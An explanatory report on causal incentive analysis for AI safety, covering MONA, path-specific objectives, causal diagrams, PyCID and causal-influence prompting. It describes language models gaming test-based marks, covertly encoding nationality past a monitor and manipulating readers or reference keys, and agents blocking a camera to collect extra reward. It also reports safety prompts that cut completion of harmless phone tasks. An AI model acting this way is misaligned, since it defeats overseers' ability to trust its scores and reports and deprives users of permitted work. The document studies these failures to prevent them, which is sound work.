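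Standard learners almost always defected. Population-based training trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this method, large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent, although the reward was unchanged. Learners that had cooperated began the next round better off, so they were more likely to be copied. The same thing happened in a prediction task where a bad forecast made the next one easier.

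A learner can fail this test even without a population. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning that counted only the current reward, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly saw the table's two rewards for matching moves, −0.5 for defecting twice and 0 for cooperating twice. Cooperation therefore looked better, even though switching to defection would have earned a higher immediate reward.

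Population-based training includes a selection step that a diagram of a single move leaves out. This step works like a second decision with a longer-term score. The developers of the medicines system would add such a step if they ran several versions and kept the best-rated ones each month. A version whose answers made readers easier to please the following week would tend to survive, even if the developers had trained it on each answer separately.

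Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a replacement at every step. Rotation didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever topic they see and return more often if they like it. Population-based training made this recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn to exploit the incentive.

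Farquhar and colleagues tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. To decide which recommenders get copied, they used a score calculated as if users' interests hadn't responded to the recommendations. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less under all three approximations of this score than under the ordinary one. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty, which the researchers had chosen not to protect, changed about as much as before. Rotating the recommenders slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because rotation made the recommenders more accurate.

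Users' interests still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations moved them somewhat. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows each user the same topic, which changes her interests in this simulation whether or not the system gains from the change. Users' interests are therefore not stable here, and the path-specific objective could remove only the drift that came from the incentive.

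### Approving one step at a time

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, is a training method for tasks with several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent plans in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action a₁ with all the rewards that follow it, including those it earns through the later states s₂ and s₃:

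a₁ → s₂ → r₂ and s₂ → s₃ → r₃

Under MONA, the action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be:

a₁ → r₁ (immediate reward plus approval)

The action still affects s₂ and s₃, but neither has a path to anything the agent gets credit for. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step and none on later ones. Any planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. The result requires that approval not depend on what actually happens after the action. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step.

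"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another language model marked the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's mark depended on how many of them it passed. The researchers told the model to program badly at the start, so that training had something to improve. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor programs could pass. It got high marks, but its programs did badly on hidden, better tests, whereas training with MONA led to lower marks and better programs.

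In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the penalties fell below 0.002 out of 1 under both training methods. But the ordinarily trained model still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions were unaffected, and its score was about the best possible without knowing the nationality.

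The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original project's published data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

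Those MONA agents had an ideal source of approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. Farquhar and colleagues found that with less accurate approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, and planning further ahead made the camera trick more likely.

They also tested approval based on outcomes. In the loan task, they passed each rewritten application to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the score for that decision as approval. This reopens a path:

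a₁ → frozen model's decision → approval

The system learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which affected the frozen model's decisions. Basing approval on what happens after an action brought back the behaviour that MONA was meant to prevent here, even though it may seem more reliable.

Heath tried to learn the approval from examples by training classifiers to predict intended behaviour and hacking, and using the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never used the camera trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, mostly with a single random seed and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent rarely accomplished anything, so it had little opportunity to cheat, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval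 is safe.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. A slanted answer about medicines is also a single step, so if the reader's rating served as the immediate reward, the model would still have an incentive to slant it.

MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players during the game and later proved brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures they expected people to notice and fix. They intended it for much more capable systems, and for special cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

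### Optimal policies and learned ones

The incentive criteria assume an optimal policy, but a trained system may fail to act on an incentive, as happened with the news recommenders whose accuracy was below 60%. Developers shouldn't rely on such failures for safety, because a more accurate recommender or a different training method can reveal the incentive while the score stays the same.

A system can also keep habits that its score discourages. In one run of the loan task, the MONA researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. After ordinary training, it still hinted at nationality instead of mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that this affected what it tried during training. A diagram of the loan task wouldn't show that tendency, because it came from earlier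 training.

Earlier training could give a model goals as well as habits. Language models learn to predict one token at a time but can still write coherent paragraphs, so training a model one step at a time doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. If a model has acquired a character of its own, it may carry out a harmful plan that MONA training never rewarded.

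Removing an incentive can also leave existing behaviour in place. Suppose the medicines system learned a slanted style from advertisements in its earlier training data. If the developers now score it by rating and hold belief fixed, plain and slanted answers get the same score, so training favours neither and the slant will probably survive. To remove it, the developers have to penalise slanted answers directly, as the fact-checker does, and then check whether the finished system still gives them.

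## Checking the diagram against a real deployment

Each of these training methods removes a path from a diagram, and none of them helps if the real system has a second path that nobody drew. The descendant rule and the graphical criteria have the same weakness, because they apply only to models that fit the given graph, and a deployment with an extra causal link doesn't fit it. Developers therefore need evidence that the deployment has no influences missing from the diagram, and logs of the system's past behaviour often can't provide it.

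### Different incentives behind the same data

Everitt and colleagues' two diagrams that fit the same data, mentioned earlier in connection with recommenders, come from a very small example, and Carey prints the equations in his thesis. A decision D is 0 or 1, and a variable X always copies it. In one model, the score depends on both:

$X = D, \qquad U = X + D$

In the other, X has no effect on the score:

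$X = D, \qquad U = 2D$

Under either model and any policy, every log entry has either all three variables at 0, or D and X at 1 and U at 2. If an agent chooses 1 but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the score falls from 2 to 1 when U = X + D, so there is an instrumental control incentive on X. When U = 2D, the score stays at 2 and there is no such incentive.

Both texts add that X has positive value of control when U = X + D. That is true only if X can exceed 1. If X is always 0 or 1, the agent already gets the highest possible score and would gain nothing by setting X.

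An experimenter can tell the models apart by setting X to 0 while the agent chooses 1. If X sometimes failed to copy D for reasons unrelated to the score, the experimenter could instead check the logs to see whether the score followed X or D.

Developers of the medicines system could face this problem if they score answers by reader ratings. Suppose slanted answers always reassure readers, plain ones never do, and slanted answers always get good ratings. The developers then can't tell from the logs whether readers give good ratings because they feel reassured (B → S) or because they like the style (A → S). Ratings from a few readers who misread a slanted answer and stayed worried would help settle this, unless whatever made them misread it, such as tiredness, also affected their ratings.

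The direction of an arrow also matters. In a second pair of models, X and Y are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is X + D. An agent that could set Y to 1 would raise its best expected score from 1.5 to 2 if Y determines X, but would gain nothing if X determines Y. The decision affects neither variable, so experimenting with it would not reveal the arrow's direction. For the medicines system, Y might be a national drug database that always agrees with the reference key. Influence over the database would be worth having only if the key's editors copy from it, not if the database copies from the key.

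Value of information is an exception, since Everitt and colleagues point out that their results on it don't require causal arrows. The term means what an agent would gain by observing a variable before it decides.

### Designing incentives without knowing the causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved a related result about people who adapt to a scoring rule. In one of their examples, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants find out and contribute more. The same hiring data could arise whether contributing makes people better engineers or better engineers merely tend to contribute more. In the first case, the filter leads applicants to improve. In the second, the extra contributions raise their scores without improving their skill, which the paper calls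 gaming.

Their theorem imagines a procedure that always solves the design problem. Someone gives it the data and the cost of changing each feature, and it either finds a classifier that makes people improve on average or reports that none exists. Miller and colleagues show that anyone with such a procedure could use it to discover causes:

1. Take two variables that are directly connected, where the direction of the arrow is unknown.
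2. Call one of them the quality to improve, and set the costs so that people can afford to change only the other.
3. Run the procedure. It finds a classifier if the arrow runs from the changeable variable to the quality, and fails if the arrow runs the other way.

Running the procedure once for each connection gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. Data alone generally can't determine these directions, so the procedure must have contained causal knowledge from the start. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average.

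Even the right graph isn't enough to predict what a classifier will encourage. In another of the paper's examples, a cause X raises the quality Y, which in turn raises a symptom Z, and the classifier looks only at Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people will change both, which improves the quality, instead of just faking the symptom.

Miller and colleagues studied people who face a classifier, and their theorem doesn't cover the incentives of an AI system. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues conclude that inferring most types of incentive requires a causal model, but they also list extending the theorem to other incentives as future work. For instrumental control incentives, the models with U = X + D and U = 2D show that data alone isn't enough, because they produce identical data but have different incentives.

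### Adding arrows to the medicines diagram

Scoring by key looked like the safest of the three rules because the only variable with an instrumental control incentive was the score itself. That conclusion depends on there being no arrow to the key from the answer or anything downstream of the answer, but two ordinary office arrangements would add one.

Suppose a clerk prepares the key. When he is in a hurry, which is 10% of the time, he copies the system's answer instead of looking up the entry. This adds the arrow A → K. Take the earlier question, where the entry is "safe" with probability 0.8. The answer "safe" now earns

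$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$

If the system still answered "safe" but the key were what it would have been after "unsafe", the expected score would be 0.72 instead of 0.82, so there is now an instrumental control incentive on the key. The best verdict on this question is still "safe", so the developers would see nothing wrong. But the system now scores higher when its answers are more likely to be copied. If the clerk copies 10% of confident answers and only 5% of hedged ones, a hedged "safe" has an expected score of 0.81, and training will slowly favour confidence.

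The other arrow is W → K. Suppose the publisher revises its entries using reports of illness, and the developers wait for the new edition before they mark the answers. For simplicity, suppose also that the revised entry depends on a single reader, becoming "unsafe" if she is unwell and "safe" if she is well. In the earlier figures for a harmful pair of drugs, 32% of readers are unwell after the answer "safe" and 23% after "unsafe", so "safe" scores an average of 0.68 and "unsafe" an average of 0.23.

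A system that writes free text can score higher. It can give the verdict "safe" but add enough alarming detail that every reader skips one of the drugs. Only 10% of them are then unwell, so the answer scores 0.9. The reference work will usually then list a harmful combination as safe, because nobody who read the answer took the drugs together.

The graphical criteria give the following lists, again leaving out A:

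| Diagram under scoring by key | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| As first drawn | Q, K, S | S |
| With A → K | Q, K, S | K, S |
| With A → K and W → K | Q, B, C, W, K, S | B, C, W, K, S |

The arrow W → K alone produces the last row, because it completes the path A → B → C → W → K → S. Adding this arrow, which the diagram omitted, makes the shortest of the three scoring rules' lists longer than the list for scoring by outcome.

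A missing arrow can create a new instrumental control incentive only if it runs from the decision, or something downstream of it, to the score or a variable with a path to the score. The value of control column lists every such endpoint, so the developers should look for undrawn arrows into those variables. The key needs particular attention because it has value of control in the original diagram but no path from the decision, and a single missing arrow would add one.

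This shortens the search considerably. One could add any of 18 further arrows to the original diagram without creating a cycle or drawing an arrow out of the score. Only seven of them would create a new incentive: an arrow to K from A, B, C or W, or an arrow to S from B, C or W. The developers can check the three arrows into the score by reading the scoring code. The four arrows into the key take more work, because they depend on who edits the reference work and what those people read. (The question Q also has value of control. An arrow into it from the answer would make a cycle, so a leak there would have to reach a later question, with its own node.)

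The test also suggests a fix. The developers can save a copy of the key before the system answers, keep it where the system can't write to it, and mark against that copy. The answer then can't change the mark by altering the key.

An arrow missing from the diagram is less worrying if it leads into a variable without value of control, but the influence it leaves out can still cause harm. Suppose readers' ratings determine the score, so the key has no path to it. If the clerk copied the system's answers into the reference work, the system could fill it with mistakes, though it would gain nothing by doing so.

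### Evidence that an arrow is absent

Code and design documents are the natural place to start. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but note that these often follow directly from design choices. That is true of the arrows into the decision and the score, since developers choose what the system sees and write the program that scores it. It is much less true of arrows that involve readers, clerks and publishers. For example, the scoring program's code may show which file it loads the key from, but not who edits that file.

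Documents also go out of date. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change over time are hard to express in a causal diagram, and a deployment can gain an arrow whenever someone connects a new tool or widens an account's permissions. The same applies to a closed test environment, whose diagram has no arrow from the system's commands to any outside computer. The network plan shows what the engineers intended, so someone still has to test whether the network behaves that way.

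Experiments on the live system can reveal arrows that nobody intended. The developers could look for a path from the answer to the key by withholding answers to a random half of questions and checking whether the key's entries for those questions later differ from the rest. They could also put a distinctive, harmless phrase in some answers and search later editions of the key for it. To find out what the score depends on, they have to change something other than the answer, as the models with U = X + D and U = 2D show. For example, they could alter an entry in a test copy of the key and see whether the score changes.

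A negative result from such experiments only limits how common an effect can be. If the developers trace 1,000 answers and none alters the key, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that gives a million answers a year could alter 3,000 entries. The test also covers only the answers traced. If the marking program misreads one unusual format, a thousand normal answers may never trigger the fault, but training searches for whatever scores well and may find it.

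### Software for drawing and checking diagrams

Once someone has a diagram, a computer can do the rest of the stress test. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library for this. The user lists the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. The library reports which variables admit value of information, value of control, instrumental control incentives and response incentives. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to changes in that variable. A short loop could try all 18 extra arrows in the medicines diagram, and the same loop would work on a diagram too large to check by eye.

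Fox and colleagues demonstrate the PyCID library with the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. The predictor takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. PyCID identifies a response incentive on race, because the predictor can use the school and the school depends on race. After one command deletes the arrow from the school to the predictor, no variable admits a response incentive.

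That redesign works only if the new diagram is accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that race still has value of information after the change, so a predictor that could infer race would use it. They warn that this can happen through unanticipated correlations between race and the things the predictor does see. Variables with value of information are therefore the ones to check for missing arrows into the decision, much as variables with value of control are the ones to check for missing arrows out of it. The medicines key needs both checks. If the system's searchable documents include a copy of the reference work, the diagram is missing an arrow K → A. The system can then get full marks by copying, and the marks no longer measure what it knows.

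PyCID doesn't check whether the user's arrows are correct. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model draw the diagram instead, and tried this with agents that control phones and run code. The model reads its task and its list of possible actions, then builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. The researchers' software turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the model's prompt. Before each action, the model has to find its current stage in the diagram and work out how to act more safely and helpfully. After each action, it can revise the diagram based on what it has seen.

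On RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 test cases that ask an agent to run or write harmful code, the method beat both an ordinary prompt and a prompt that told the model to put safety first:

| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
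| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The paper's headline 16% gain for GPT-4o on this benchmark is in percentage points. On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated phone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a diagram refused 86% of high-risk tasks. On AgentHarm, whose tasks are often openly malicious, the method's advantage over existing safety prompts was smaller.

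With this prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for permission before reading the user's text messages. Hahm and colleagues nevertheless describe the side effects as not noticeable. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse more without help.

These results are good evidence that drawing a diagram makes a model act more carefully, but weak evidence that the diagrams are right. The software that checks them looks for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults, so it would pass a medicines diagram that lacked the arrow from the answer to the key. In the paper's example of a coding agent, the utility nodes stand for helpfulness and safety, which the model says it should pursue. But an incentive analysis needs the score that training actually rewarded, which a model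 may not know. If developers relied on these diagrams when deciding what to permit, each diagram would be another output that affects a reader's beliefs.

### Taking the graph from the agent's own world model

A capable agent may know how its surroundings work, perhaps better than its developers do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that in some tasks it must have such knowledge. If an agent can find the best policy after each of a large set of changes to its environment, then an experimenter who sees only those policies can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that affect the score. The result holds for almost all models that meet the theorem's conditions, except in special cases, such as when a variable affects the spread of the score but not its average.

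The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the medicines system is optimal under scoring by key, and nobody has told the experimenter how often the entry for a certain question is "safe". Call that probability p. The experimenter replaces a random fraction q of the entries with "unsafe" and lets the system adapt. The system prefers "safe" as long as

$(1 - q)\,p > 0.5$

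If it switches to "unsafe" when q reaches 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. With enough mixtures of this kind, the experimenter can also recover the arrows.

The reconstruction is approximate if the agent is only nearly optimal. If the system may fall short of the best score by up to 0.1, it might switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, and the same observation implies that p is between 0.72 and 0.88. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small, and that the recovered graph may leave out weak arrows. An effect may therefore exist even where that graph has no arrow.

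More importantly here, the theorem covers only tasks where the decision doesn't affect anything that in turn affects the score. In those tasks, only the score can have an instrumental control incentive. Scoring by key qualifies as first drawn, but not once the clerk starts copying answers. Scoring by rating and scoring by outcome don't qualify either. The reconstruction therefore depends on the most worrying arrows being absent. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a successor that deals with the excluded tasks, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

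The recovered graph also includes only the variables that affect the score. If answers were scored by key, it would contain the question and the key but not the reader's belief, what she takes or how she feels in the morning. A system that gains nothing from those variables doesn't need to learn about them, so its world model may omit its side effects.

Later work examines what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that such an agent must have learned a model that predicts what its actions lead to, and gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to the conditions in its title. The 2025 paper also proves that an optimal agent that looks only one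 step ahead doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead to each outcome. This is a drawback for developers who use MONA, because a system trained one step at a time has less need to learn a model they could extract.

Carey has other doubts about relying on an agent's world model. Real systems can't adapt to every possible change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have a full causal model. Even when a system encodes the answers to causal questions, they may be spread over millions of weights that are hard to read or edit. And the theorem guarantees only a model that predicts the results of interventions, which isn't always enough to measure the strength of an incentive. Carey suggests testing whether leading systems contain causal models at all, as researchers have begun to do with programs that play chess and Othello.

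The agent's model can also differ from the world. If a medicines system's model doesn't include the clerk copying its answers, it will have no arrow from A to K, though it may acquire one after another month of training. The model could also contain an arrow that doesn't exist in the world. Developers therefore can't use it to certify that a path is missing, but an arrow that appears in the agent's model and not in theirs is a good reason to check how the key gets made.
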